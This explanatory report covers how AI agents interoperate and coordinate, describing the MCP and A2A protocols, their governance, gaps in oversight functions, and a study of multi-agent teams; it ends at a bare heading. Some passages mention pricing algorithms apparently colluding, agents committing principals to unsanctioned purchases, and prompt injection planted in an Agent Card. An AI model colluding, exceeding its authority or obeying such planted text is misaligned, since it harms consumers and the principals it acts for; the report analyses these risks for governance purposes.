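# Interoperability and coordination among AI systems: benefits, risks and governance

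## What it means for AI systems to interoperate and to coordinate

An AI agent is a software system that works towards a goal over many steps, usually built around a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text). Interoperability is the ability of separately built systems to exchange information and use it correctly. Coordination is the adjustment of agents' actions to one another, with or without messages between them. Both now matter in practice because companies, public bodies and private users run their own agents, some of which deal with agents that others built and control. A travel assistant that can reach an airline's sales agent directly may save its owner time comparing websites. The same connection can carry a mistake or an attack from one owner's system into another's, and groups of agents sometimes act together in ways that none of their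 owners asked for.

### Agents, principals and protocols

An agent, unlike a chatbot, works in a loop. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count a system as an agent only if its model repeatedly plans how to make progress on the task, acts with the tools available to it, and observes the outcome. The Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents* contrasts a chatbot, which answers and waits, with an agent, which checks what its action did and changes its approach if the plan isn't working. Ordinary software around the model turns its output into actions, such as a database query or a payment, and feeds the results back in.

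An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. How closely two agents' goals align depends a good deal on whether they have the same principal. A company that sets five agents to work on one document can give them all the same goal. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent will usually have goals that only partly overlap, since the buyer and seller both want a sale but prefer different prices.

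Agents can affect one another through many kinds of channel. Reid and colleagues include structured requests between programs, messages in ordinary language, and files that two agents both read and write. A protocol is an agreed format and sequence of messages that lets separately built systems communicate over such a channel. Two prominent protocols for agents are MCP (Model Context Protocol), which connects an agent to tools and data, and A2A (Agent2Agent), which lets one agent find another and hand it a task.

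### Four levels of interoperability

Suppose a traveller asks her AI assistant to book a refundable return flight for under 400 euros. The assistant acts for her and deals with an AI sales agent that acts for the airline. The companies that built the two agents have had no contact with each other. What has to be in place for the booking to work?

The European Union has a model of interoperability for public administrations. Interoperable Europe's *Interoperability layers* distinguishes technical, semantic, organisational and legal interoperability. The current edition dates from 2017, according to Living-in.EU's *Webinar*, and Interoperable Europe (2026) reported in May that its revision was still in progress. The current edition therefore predates language-model agents, but the four levels fit the flight booking quite well.

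Interoperability at the technical level means that messages get through. The assistant has to find the airline's system, open a secure connection and send a request that the airline's software can read. Failures at this level are usually easy to notice because the assistant gets an error and doesn't buy the ticket.

The semantic level concerns meaning, or in the framework's phrase, "what is sent is what is understood". The traveller wants "refundable" to mean money back on her card, but the airline may use the word for a travel credit, minus a fee. Her assistant asks for a refundable fare, the airline's agent offers one, and both messages are valid, but the traveller learns of the difference only when she cancels a month later. Reid and colleagues call this semantic divergence, where two parties use the same field names, status flags or units with different practical meanings. They add that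 a receiving agent can misinterpret a message even when both sides use a schema, which is a fixed template for data. A schema can define a "refundable" field that holds yes or no without specifying what a "yes" commits the airline to do.

Organisational interoperability means that each side's procedures fit together. Suppose the airline holds a fare for fifteen minutes, but the traveller's employer requires a manager to approve any trip above 300 euros, which takes until the next morning. The booking fails even though every message arrives and both systems interpret it correctly. Under the European framework, achieving this level of interoperability means documenting and aligning business processes and responsibilities, which is mostly work for people rather than software.

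Finally, at the legal level, the deal has to bind someone. If the assistant accepts a non-refundable fare at 420 euros, it must be clear whether the traveller owes the money. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the status of AI agents' contractual obligations, and of accountability for the harm they cause, as underdeveloped. One risk is what Reid and colleagues call an unsanctioned transaction, in which an agent commits its principal to something beyond its current authority, often because the system checked that authority at the start of the job and not at the moment of purchase. For example, the traveller might call off the trip at noon, but her assistant might still buy the ticket afterwards. A cancellation window, a limited period in which the principal can reverse the commitment, would reduce the damage.

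*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the subject into two parts, technical and regulatory, where the regulatory part means consistency between the rules of different countries and standards bodies. This division is sensible for a firm that sells AI products across borders, but it has no separate category for misunderstandings like the "refundable" problem, which are hard to catch because nothing appears to break.

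### The economic case for a common standard

If twenty systems all need to exchange data and each pair builds its own connection, they need 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 connections. If all twenty adopt a common standard, each builds one connection to that standard, for a total of 20. Adding a twenty-first system then takes one new connection instead of twenty. The gap widens as the number of systems grows, because n systems need n(n − 1)/2 pairwise connections but only n connections to a standard. For a hundred systems, the totals are 4,950 and 100.

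Somebody has to write each connection between two systems and repair it whenever either side changes its software. Marro and Torr (2025), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, note that many possible integrations are never built because building and maintaining them would cost more than the expected benefit.

Interoperability also affects competition. A service has network effects when its value to each user rises with the number of other users. These effects favour services that are already large, since airlines join the services travellers use, which attracts more travellers. A common standard lets a new airline reach every compatible assistant from its first day, without first building its own user base. It also lowers switching costs, meaning the time, money or data a user loses by moving to a rival, and makes it easier to use several services side by side (multi-homing).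 Marro and Torr cite evidence that lower switching costs are associated with more user turnover and stronger competition, but acknowledge that some researchers doubt this holds everywhere.

Large incumbents can have reason to resist interoperability because it makes it easier for customers to leave. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a restaurant can't take its Yelp profile to Google, and that an agent developer could similarly keep customers by making its reputation system incompatible with everyone else's.

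This case may be weaker now that agents can do the translating, because the number of connections, 190, matters much less if each takes almost no effort to build. Marro and Torr argue that language-model agents make interoperability easy without any shared standard. An agent can compare two data formats, infer which fields correspond and write the conversion code. Where a company offers no interface for software, an agent can use the website intended for people. On WebArena, a test of tasks on websites, the success rate rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78.24% for humans. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) extends the argument to switching suppliers, since agents could carry out the whole move.

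This argument seems right about engineering costs but less convincing about the rest. Marro and Torr themselves warn that agents can invent a correspondence between fields, or drop a field, and so corrupt data without anyone noticing. Each of 190 improvised translations can get "refundable" wrong, whereas people can argue over a shared definition once and then check systems against it. Translation also doesn't stop the fare from expiring before the manager wakes up, or change terms of service that forbid automated access. Lock-in may also shift to the companies that run the agents, since a company whose agents handle most bookings would have bargaining power over airlines, much as platforms do today.

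The network effects that spread a standard also make it hard to abandon. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that anyone who leaves a common protocol may lose important traffic, and that the benefits of leaving may appear only once enough others leave too. As a result, an insecure protocol could stay in use for years.

### Coordination without a connection, and the reverse

It would be natural to assume that agents coordinate once they are interoperable, and that they can't coordinate otherwise. Neither is true.

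Agents can act alike without communicating, either by following a convention, as strangers do when they drive on the same side of the road, or by reacting to the same information. If thousands of travel assistants watch the same public fare and each has a rule to buy below 200 euros, they will all buy within the same minute when the fare drops below that price. Reid and colleagues call this correlated decision-making. They also describe agents that influence one another only through a shared environment, as when one agent changes a calendar and another plans around the change.

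Copies of the same model might be able to cooperate without communicating or having dealt with each other before. Hammond and colleagues discuss the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. An agent that faces a near-copy of itself might reason that the copy will probably make the same choice, and cooperate for that reason. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, but agents that act on it could still cooperate.

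The opposite failure, in which systems can communicate but don't coordinate, is more familiar. The fare expired even though the assistant and the airline's agent had a working connection. Even with compatible procedures and a better message format, an agent may have an incentive to withhold information. The airline's agent, for example, gains nothing by revealing that half the seats are empty.

A regulator who bans messages between pricing agents may still see coordinated prices, and a company that installs a shared protocol still has to check whether its agents work together.

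### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of groups of agents by whether the agents have the same objectives and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite a shared goal, such as that of teammates who win or lose together. Agents competing for the same prize don't share a goal in this sense. To illustrate miscoordination, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, on the American practice of pulling to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. A separate model described each road scene to both. Untrained copies failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations (5%), and the trained ones failed in 31 of 40 (77.5%), although each was following its own rule correctly. The test shows that two agents can fail together even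 when each is competent on its own. It is weak evidence of how often this would happen on real roads, because the researchers built the clash of conventions into it, the sample is small and the model is long out of date.

Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate and end up with an outcome that could be improved for at least one of them without making anyone else worse off. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the others. One such assistant would be a nuisance, but if every diner had one, restaurants would appear fully booked while half their tables were empty.

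Collusion is cooperation at the expense of others in settings, such as markets, where people rely on competition. Petrol stations in Germany began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite research that found margins rose at stations with competitors nearby, and they take this as a strong indication that the algorithms had adapted to collude.

The distinction matters because progress in AI affects the three problems differently. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because they arise from the agents' goals, which more capable agents pursue more effectively. Better models and protocols are therefore a plausible remedy only for miscoordination.

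They then name seven risk factors, conditions that can lead to any of these failures:

- information asymmetries, where one agent knows something relevant that another doesn't
- network effects, here in a different sense from the economists': a small change in some agents, or in who connects to whom, alters the behaviour of the whole group
- selection pressures, where training or competition favours agents with undesirable habits
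- destabilising dynamics, such as feedback loops between agents that adapt to one another
- commitment and trust, where agents can't make believable promises and so miss deals that would benefit both sides, or use commitments to make threats
- emergent agency, where a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has
- multi-agent security, meaning attacks and weak points that exist only because many agents interact.

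The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, published in February 2025, lists what could go wrong when AI systems interoperate and coordinate, and almost entirely sets aside the benefits. It acknowledges that most of the dynamics it describes had not yet emerged.

### Singular, federated and open settings

Whether anyone can correct such a failure depends partly on who governs the agents involved. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

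In a singular setting, one organisation governs all the agents. The airline might run one agent that sorts customers' requests and another that handles refunds. It can rewrite or switch off either agent, and it trusts them because it knows where they came from. If the two use "refundable" differently, the airline can resolve the difference internally.

In a federated setting, several organisations accept common rules, and each controls only its own agents. For example, a booking marketplace's terms might define a refundable fare and bind every airline and assistant that joins. Participants rely on the common rules to trust one another.

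In an open setting, no single authority governs all the agents. When the traveller's assistant finds a guesthouse's agent on the public web, nobody vouches for either to the other, so each should start by distrusting the other and verify what it can. Common rules can still develop if enough participants adopt the same standards, but nobody can require the guesthouse to do so.

Where an organisation deploys its agents determines which setting it enters, however capable the agents are. The traveller's assistant could operate in two of these settings in one afternoon of a single trip. The further a setting extends beyond one organisation, the fewer of the available controls that organisation can apply itself.

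### How much agents were coordinating in mid-2026

Reid and colleagues spoke to people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that sell agents, and concluded that "multi-agent coordination by design is rare". Most of the organisations they consulted had several agents but weren't building systems that explicitly connected them. The researchers had not yet seen an organisation deliberately link agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. Their evidence comes from conversations (the acknowledgements thank ten people for advice on industry practice), not a count of deployments, and they present it as a snapshot of a fast-moving field.

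Organisations used agents mainly to help staff and to deal with customers. Internal agents helped with coding, research and scheduling, where a person or a program could check the output. Customer-facing agents had narrow jobs and strict limits, because a public mistake could damage the firm's reputation or break sector rules. In some of these systems, one agent directed queries to a specialist. Usually, though, only one agent was active at a time, and it received the whole earlier conversation, which left little room for misunderstanding.

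Coding was the main exception. Commercial coding tools already ran several worker agents in parallel under an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among the others and checks or combines their results. The words "by design" also do not rule out unplanned encounters. Agents working for different employees of one company could meet through a shared document, calendar or codebase.

Consumers faced fewer obstacles than companies. They were running broad-purpose agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes without needing approval from a risk department, and Reid and colleagues report that such agents had started to use companies' customer services. An airline may find a traveller's agent using its customer service chat before it has decided whether to deal with agents.

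## MCP and A2A: connecting agents from different makers

An airline's customer service chat is awkward for two agents to use because it was designed for people. MCP and A2A are protocols that attempt to give agents their own way to connect. Both are open, so any company can build on them, and a single job can use both.

Suppose the traveller tells her assistant to find a free long weekend in November, book a refundable return flight to Lisbon for under 400 euros, and put it in her calendar. The assistant can use MCP to check her calendar and add the flight to it, and A2A to arrange the booking with the airline's sales agent.

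### MCP: reaching a calendar

An MCP server is a program that gives agents access to a service, in this case the calendar. An MCP client is the part of the assistant's software that connects to the server. When the language model outputs a request to check the calendar, the client turns it into a message and sends it to the server. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, like this arrangement because the application around the client can apply its own policy before a message goes out.

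A server can offer tools, resources and prompts. Tools are functions the agent can run, such as "find events" or "add event". Resources are data it can read, such as an employer's travel policy. Prompts are reusable instructions for a common job, such as planning a work trip.

The client asks the server for its list of tools, which describes each tool and the inputs it takes. The model picks one, and the client sends a call. Slightly shortened, it looks like this:

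```
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: find_events

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "find_events",
    "arguments": { "from": "2026-11-01", "to": "2026-11-30" },
    "_meta": {
      "protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "clientInfo": { "name": "travel-assistant", "version": "1.0" },
      "clientCapabilities": { "elicitation": {} }
    }
  }
}
```

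The "jsonrpc" field gives the version of JSON-RPC, the general format for requests between programs that MCP builds on. The "id" lets the client match the reply to the request. The "method" field gives the operation, "name" gives the tool, and "arguments" holds the tool's inputs. The "_meta" block identifies the sender's software and lists the MCP version it uses and the optional features it supports. The two lines at the top repeat the operation and the tool so that a company's gateway can route or block the call without reading the message body.

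Sometimes the server needs input from the user before it can finish. When the assistant tries to add the flight, for example, the calendar server may find that it overlaps with a dentist's appointment. The server then returns an "input_required" result with a question for the traveller and the expected form of the answer, here yes or no. The client shows her the question and repeats the original call with her answer attached. This is called elicitation in MCP. According to the project's specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a server may do this in reply to only three kinds of request: calling a tool, reading a resource or fetching a prompt.

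Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) lets a user accept, decline or cancel a server's request for information. Closing the window without choosing counts as cancelling. The client must show which server is asking and let the user correct her answer before sending it. A server must not use a form to ask for passwords or card details. It must send her to a web page instead, and what she types there never passes through the assistant or its language model.

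All this only partly addresses the unsanctioned purchases that Reid and colleagues worry about, because the rules on elicitation allow a server to ask the traveller before committing her to something but don't require it. If a shop's developers left the question out, the shop's server will act on the call. The traveller's protection then depends on whatever approval steps the assistant's maker built in.

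### What the July 2026 revision changed

MCP names its versions by date, and the current one is 2026-07-28. In the previous version, from November 2025, a client began with a handshake and received a session number that it had to include in every later message. The session tied the client to one copy of the server. The new version drops the handshake and the session. Every message now carries all the information about the sender that the server needs, so a company that runs fifty copies of a server can let any of them answer. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced this as one of the changes developers had requested most often.

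A server that must keep data between calls, such as the contents of a half-filled shopping basket, now gives the model an identifier, which the model passes back with each later call. Model Context Protocol (2026) published the release candidate in May and argued that this approach often works better than a hidden session, because the model can see the identifier and carry it from one tool to another.

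The revision also redesigned elicitation, which lets a server ask the user a question. Previously, the client and server had to keep a connection open for this. Supabase, a database company, said in the July announcement that its server had no easy way to ask questions under the old design, and that it looked forward to confirming with users before a query deletes their data. Servers may now ask only while working on a client's request, so that "a user is never prompted out of nowhere".

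There is at least one drawback. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog (2026), a client can no longer resume a broken reply and has to send the request again with a new ID. This hardly matters for a calendar search, but it could for a purchase, because the connection may break after the server has charged the card and before the confirmation arrives. The traveller may then pay twice unless the shop's software recognises the second request as a repeat.

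The maintainers also moved "tasks", MCP's method for jobs that take minutes or hours, out of the core and into an optional extension. They adopted a rule that a feature stays in the protocol for at least twelve months after they deprecate it (advise against new use and plan to remove it).

### A2A: dealing with the airline's agent

An agent that accepts work through A2A publishes an Agent Card, a structured description of what it does and how to reach it. A shortened card for the airline might look like this:

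```
{
  "name": "Example Air sales agent",
  "description": "Finds and sells Example Air flights.",
  "provider": { "organization": "Example Air" },
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true, "pushNotifications": false },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text"],
  "skills": [{
    "id": "book-flight",
    "name": "Book a flight",
    "description": "Offers fares and issues tickets.",
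    "tags": ["travel"],
    "examples": ["Refundable return to Lisbon in November"]
  }],
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
    "protocolBinding": "GRPC",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0",
    "url": "(the agent's address)"
  }]
}
```

- "name" and "description" tell people and other agents what the agent is for.
- "provider" is the organisation behind it, and "version" is the version of the agent rather than of A2A.
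- "capabilities" lists optional features. This agent can stream updates while it works, but can't contact the client later on its own initiative.
- The input and output modes are the kinds of content it accepts and returns.
- "skills" are the jobs it offers, with search tags and sample requests.
- "supportedInterfaces" gives the address, the technical format of the messages (gRPC, in this case) and the version of A2A, in order of preference.

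Google Cloud's field-by-field reference, *Package lf.a2a.v1*, marks an agent card's name, description, version, capabilities and interfaces as required, but not its provider. A card can therefore be valid without naming the company that runs the agent. The skill also doesn't define "refundable".

After reading the card, the assistant sends a message. In the Agentic AI Foundation's example, a message has three fields. The "role" marks which side is speaking, the "messageId" lets both sides refer to the message later, and "parts" holds the content. Here the content would be one piece of text asking for a refundable return ticket to Lisbon on the free weekend for under 400 euros.

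The airline's agent opens a task and gives it an ID. The assistant can then check the task's status periodically or keep a stream open to receive updates. In the implementation that Vectara's *A2A Protocol* documents, the stream carries status changes and pieces of the result, and closes when the task ends or pauses to wait for something. The ticket arrives as an "artifact", A2A's word for what a task produces. The assistant then enters the flight in the calendar through MCP.

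The client can also cancel a task, which stops further work but doesn't undo work already done. Vectara's server returns an error if the task has already finished. If the traveller calls off the trip a minute after the airline issues the ticket, she has to ask the airline for a refund.

Throughout, the airline's agent reveals nothing about how it works. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls this opaque execution. Agents cooperate based on what they declare and exchange, without sharing their plans or tools. An airline would be unlikely to join otherwise, since its pricing is a trade secret. Xiong and colleagues point out that this opacity also makes it harder to find the cause of a failure, verify what an agent did and decide who is liable.

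The first stable version of A2A, 1.0, came out in March 2026. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) lists its main additions. Agents can offer several message formats and agree on a version, one installation can serve several customers, and publishers can sign their cards cryptographically. Version 1.0 also lets a client list its own open tasks, so a client that loses a task's ID no longer loses the work.

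Anyone can write a card with an airline's name on it, so the signature lets the assistant check who issued the card and that nobody has altered it since. The signature can't show that the agent will behave as described. The description could also contain a prompt injection (planted text that an agent mistakes for an instruction), because another agent's model reads it.

The usual division between MCP for tools and A2A for agents is not clear-cut. An airline could present its sales agent as an MCP tool called "book flight", and the assistant calling it might get no sign that a language model was behind it. MCP's tasks extension already handles long jobs. The priorities in the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, updated in November, include work that runs for minutes and that a client can steer midway. Some overlap between the two protocols seems likely, which is one reason to put both in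 the same institution.

### The Agentic AI Foundation

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, launched MCP in November 2024 and donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation about a year later. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced the new foundation on 9 December 2025. MCPowered's *Agentic AI Foundation*, an anonymous reference page, lists three founding donations: MCP from Anthropic, goose (a program for running agents) from the payments company Block, and AGENTS.md (a format for written instructions to coding agents) from OpenAI.

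Google launched A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation. That August, IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into it. A2A stayed in the Linux Foundation's general portfolio until August 2026, when it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, as Axios reported in *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*.

The foundation began with fewer than 40 members and has grown quickly. Agentic AI Foundation (2026) counted 146 in February, and Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) put the total at 190 in May. By the time A2A joined, the foundation had more than 250 members, according to a figure it gave Axios.

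The Agentic AI Foundation charges companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation $350,000 for Platinum membership, $200,000 for Gold, and between $5,000 and $75,000 for Silver, depending on headcount. Associate members have no vote or board seat. Each Platinum member gets a guaranteed seat on the governing board and influence over strategy, the budget and the approval of new projects. There are eight Platinum places, which the foundation lists as no longer available. MCPowered names the holders as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. David Nalley of AWS chairs the board.

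The same eight companies each have one representative on the technical committee, which reviews proposals for new projects. Anyone can watch the committee's meetings, which the Agentic AI Foundation records. The board has also set up seven working groups on subjects including identity and trust, security and privacy, and agentic commerce.

Anyone who wants to change MCP writes a Specification Enhancement Proposal. Under the rules Model Context Protocol adopted, a group of engineers called the Core Maintainers meets every two weeks and decides technical direction. The Lead Maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the Core Maintainers. In April, Model Context Protocol (2026) announced a second Lead Maintainer, Den Delimarsky, and a new Core Maintainer, Clare Liguori of AWS.

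So a company that pays a large sum gets a say over the foundation's money and which projects it takes in, while a small group of appointed engineers controls the protocol's text. This seems to protect reasonably well against a single company shaping the protocol to suit its own products. It protects less well against the large companies as a group, since they hold the guaranteed board seats and can pay engineers to become maintainers.

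The small group has also been a bottleneck. The Model Context Protocol roadmap for 2026 acknowledged that every proposal needed a full review by the Core Maintainers, whatever its subject, and planned to let trusted working groups accept proposals in their own fields. The November roadmap promises faster review for proposals that fit the maintainers' priorities and a longer queue for the rest. In *A Stronger Voice*, written for the foundation in June, Pineda (2026) reported that members with practical experience often couldn't see how to start contributing.

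The foundation also has no power over the agents that use its protocols. It can change the A2A specification, but it can't expel an agent that cheats. The traveller's assistant and an unknown guesthouse's agent can exchange messages if both use A2A, but they are still in an open setting.

### Adoption figures and working connections

On the day of the July release, the MCP project claimed close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to add MCP to a product. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the figure at more than 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. Both figures show that a great many developers are using MCP, but they don't measure users or working connections, because automated systems often download the same library again each time they rebuild a program.

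Figures on use are rarer and more informative. An executive at Honeycomb, whose product helps engineers monitor software, said in the July announcement that agents now make nearly 20% of Honeycomb's interactive queries each month. This is one company's statement in another organization's press material, but it does describe agents using MCP.

The foundation says over 150 organisations support A2A and cites several live uses. Huawei uses A2A to connect Celia, the assistant in its HarmonyOS operating system, to the agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is connecting to the assistants of Huawei and other phone makers, so that a user can ask the assistant to send a message or start a call. The WeChat case is the closest to A2A's intended use, because competing companies built the app and the assistants. The foundation gives no numbers on how often these exchanges succeed.

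Conformance tests fill part of the gap. A change to MCP can't become final until the project's test suite covers it, and the project grades its official SDKs with the same suite. The Ruby SDK passed 100% of the tests, according to Model Context Protocol. These tests compare one library with the specification. An interoperability test would give one maker's assistant and another maker's server a real task and check whether the outcome was right.

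There is some evidence that products diverge in how they implement MCP. An MCP tool can return its result as unstructured content, structured data, or both. The November roadmap acknowledges that this option confused developers on both sides and "produced diverging implementations". The maintainers plan to redesign it and have scheduled the next release for 30 March 2027. The July revision also broke compatibility with older software. The Model Context Protocol library for TypeScript lets one server handle both old and new clients, but each company has to update its own products, so "supports MCP" on a product page may refer to either version.

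### Six functions that the protocols lack

Agents that can exchange tasks still have no agreed way to settle a disagreement, or to bring in a person when they can't. In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) looked for mechanisms like these in the specifications of five protocols as they stood in June.

In one example, a company has five agents decide together whether a system design complies with the rules. Somebody has to admit the agents to the group and give them roles (membership). One agent challenges a claim because it has seen no evidence that the design encrypts stored data (deliberation). The agents vote without seeing each other's votes (voting), and the record keeps the losing agent's objection (dissent). If the agents' average confidence falls below 0.6, the decision goes to a human vice-president (escalation). Afterwards, an auditor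 can reconstruct what happened from a log that nobody can secretly alter (audit).

A protocol scored two points for each function its specification fully defined, one for each it partly covered, and none for each it left out. The maximum score was 12.

| Protocol | What it standardises | Functions partly covered | Score out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Access to tools and data | Audit | 1 |
| A2A | Handing tasks to other agents | Membership | 1 |
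| ACP (Agent Communication Protocol) | Structured messages and negotiation | Membership, deliberation | 2 |
| ANP (Agent Network Protocol) | Routing messages between agents | None | 0 |
| ERC-8004 | Public registers of identity and reputation on the Ethereum blockchain | Membership, audit | 2 |

None of the five protocols fully covered any of the six functions. Of the 30 combinations, six got partial credit and 24 got none. All five protocols lacked voting, dissent and escalation to humans.

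Some of the zeros depend on strict definitions. MCP supports asking a user a question, but Kang and Diponegoro don't count this as escalation because the protocol has no rule for when a decision must go to a person. They treat A2A the same way, since a client can send a task to an agent with a human behind it but nothing in the protocol triggers this. Xiong and colleagues, by contrast, count human escalation as part of an A2A task. Kang and Diponegoro acknowledge that the partial scores involve judgement, and that their list of functions, which draws on Western organisational theory, might be different if it drew on another tradition.

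The scores are for the November 2025 version of MCP, and the July revision barely changes them. MCP earned its one point for audit partly because its sessions kept a record of the connection. The revision abolished sessions, but it also standardized the names of the labels that let a company trace one request through several systems. These traces can help an investigator, but the company that holds them can edit them. Audit therefore stays at partial credit or perhaps drops to zero. For the other functions, the changelog lists only the new method for asking users questions, which still has no rule for when to ask.

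A2A's move to a new host in August did not change its score. ACP arguably shouldn't have had a separate row, since it had merged into A2A ten months before the paper. Kang and Diponegoro expected that extensions might narrow the gap considerably within six to twelve months. The November roadmap for MCP includes planned work on agent identity and on the authority agents pass to sub-agents, but it doesn't mention voting, deliberation or dissent.

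### Should the protocols do more?

Many engineers would defend these absences on the grounds that a protocol for carrying messages should do little else, and that other layers should handle the rest. Xiong and colleagues describe MCP as a necessary layer for interoperability but not a complete solution for governance, and recommend that companies pair it with controls in their own software. Wibowo and Polyzos (2025), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, likewise treat protocols and governance as separate pillars of a safe network, alongside agent discovery and resource vetting.

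There are good reasons to keep the core of these protocols thin. The traveller's assistant and the airline's agent are buyer and seller, so they don't need a quorum. Each developer also has to build or work around every feature in the core, and features are hard to get right the first time. MCP's maintainers added a tasks feature to the core as an experiment in November 2025, and eight months later they had redesigned it and moved it out. A poor voting procedure in the core could last much longer, because a standard is hard to abandon once everyone depends on it. The July revision moved towards what the Agentic AI Foundation describes as a smaller and clearer core.

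Kang and Diponegoro argue for a new layer above the existing protocols, rather than adding all this to MCP or A2A. Both sides therefore agree that the lower layers can stay thin, but they disagree about whether anyone should standardise the layer above. A2A can already carry a vote or an objection as ordinary text, but the receiving software has no standard way to recognise it as a vote, check that it is valid or enforce the outcome. Each company has to invent its own method, so the pairwise integration work that common protocols were meant to end returns at the higher layer.

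They also observe that anyone could add these functions through A2A's extension mechanism, but nobody had done so after more than six months. They read this as neglect. It could equally mean that few people need the functions yet, which would fit Reid and colleagues' finding that organisations rarely connect several agents by design.

The case for a shared standard looks much stronger for audit and escalation than for voting, deliberation and dissent. Agents need voting only if they make decisions as a group, and few seem to. Audit and escalation matter even in the simplest deal between two parties. If the traveller disputes a non-refundable ticket for 420 euros, the assistant's log and the airline's log have to record the same events in comparable terms, and each log belongs to somebody with an interest in the outcome. Neither company can solve these problems by improving only its own controls.

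An extension to A2A or MCP could define such a record without adding to the core protocol. But it would bind only the companies that adopted it, and an airline that expects to lose disputes has little reason to do so. A booking marketplace could require its members to use the extension, but nobody can impose that requirement across the open web.

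## A controlled experiment on when teams of agents do better than one

A2A makes it easier for an agent to hand part of a job to another agent, but a group of agents doesn't always do the job better than one agent alone. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), from Google and MIT, compared the two. They kept the tasks, instructions and tools the same, and varied the language model and how the agents worked together. The current version, from 2026, covers 260 configurations, each a combination of one model, one arrangement and one set of tasks.

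### Five arrangements

- **Single agent:** one agent does the whole task.
- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator divides the task among three agents, checks what they return and combines it, over up to five rounds.
- **Decentralised:** three agents read one another's work, debate it for three rounds and settle on an answer.
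- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator is in charge, but the workers can also message one another.

The researchers used nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). They ran four of the benchmarks with all nine models, for 9 × 5 × 4 = 180 configurations. Anthropic had withdrawn one model before they ran the other two, so the paper reports 8 × 5 × 2 = 80 configurations for those.

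A team could outperform a lone agent simply by doing more work. To prevent this, the researchers aimed to give every arrangement the same computing budget, an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and reasoning tokens are those it writes while working through a problem. A team's internal messages count toward this budget.

### Where teams helped and where they hurt

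The changes in this table are relative to the lone agent's score, averaged over models.

| Benchmark | Typical task | Lone agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Analyse a company's earnings | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Find facts across many web pages | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, -35% |
| Workbench | Handle office email and calendars | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, -11% |
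| Terminal-Bench | Administer a computer by typed commands | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, -19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a bug in real software | 52.2% | Hybrid, -2.1% | Independent, -14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Craft an item in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, -39.1% | Independent, -70.0% |

The centralised team raised success on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, while independent agents cut success in Minecraft from 56.8% to 17.0%. Across all six benchmarks and four kinds of team, the average change was -0.3%.

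The records of individual attempts suggest that teams did better because their agents could work in parallel. For a question about a merger, one agent could read the news while another read the company's official filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. A lone agent worked through the same sources in sequence and didn't examine any of them in depth.

Making a wall in Minecraft takes three short steps: looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting. The team had one agent look up the recipe, another check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third do the crafting. Their messages to each other used up budget that a single agent would have spent on the task.

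Coordination takes many more turns even where it helps. A lone agent took 7.2 turns on average, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Turns also rose faster than the number of agents. A curve fitted to these averages gives about 157 turns for a team of ten, though this extrapolates well beyond the teams of three or four used to fit it.

A small side experiment may matter more to anyone hoping to connect agents from different makers. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on the web research tasks. Most combined a strong and a weak model from the same company. The only team with models from different companies put Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in charge of workers running OpenAI's GPT-5. It scored 17%, 20 percentage points below a team made up entirely of the stronger model. One team on one benchmark proves little, but the result doesn't support the idea that mixing makers is an advantage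 in itself.

### The 45% rule

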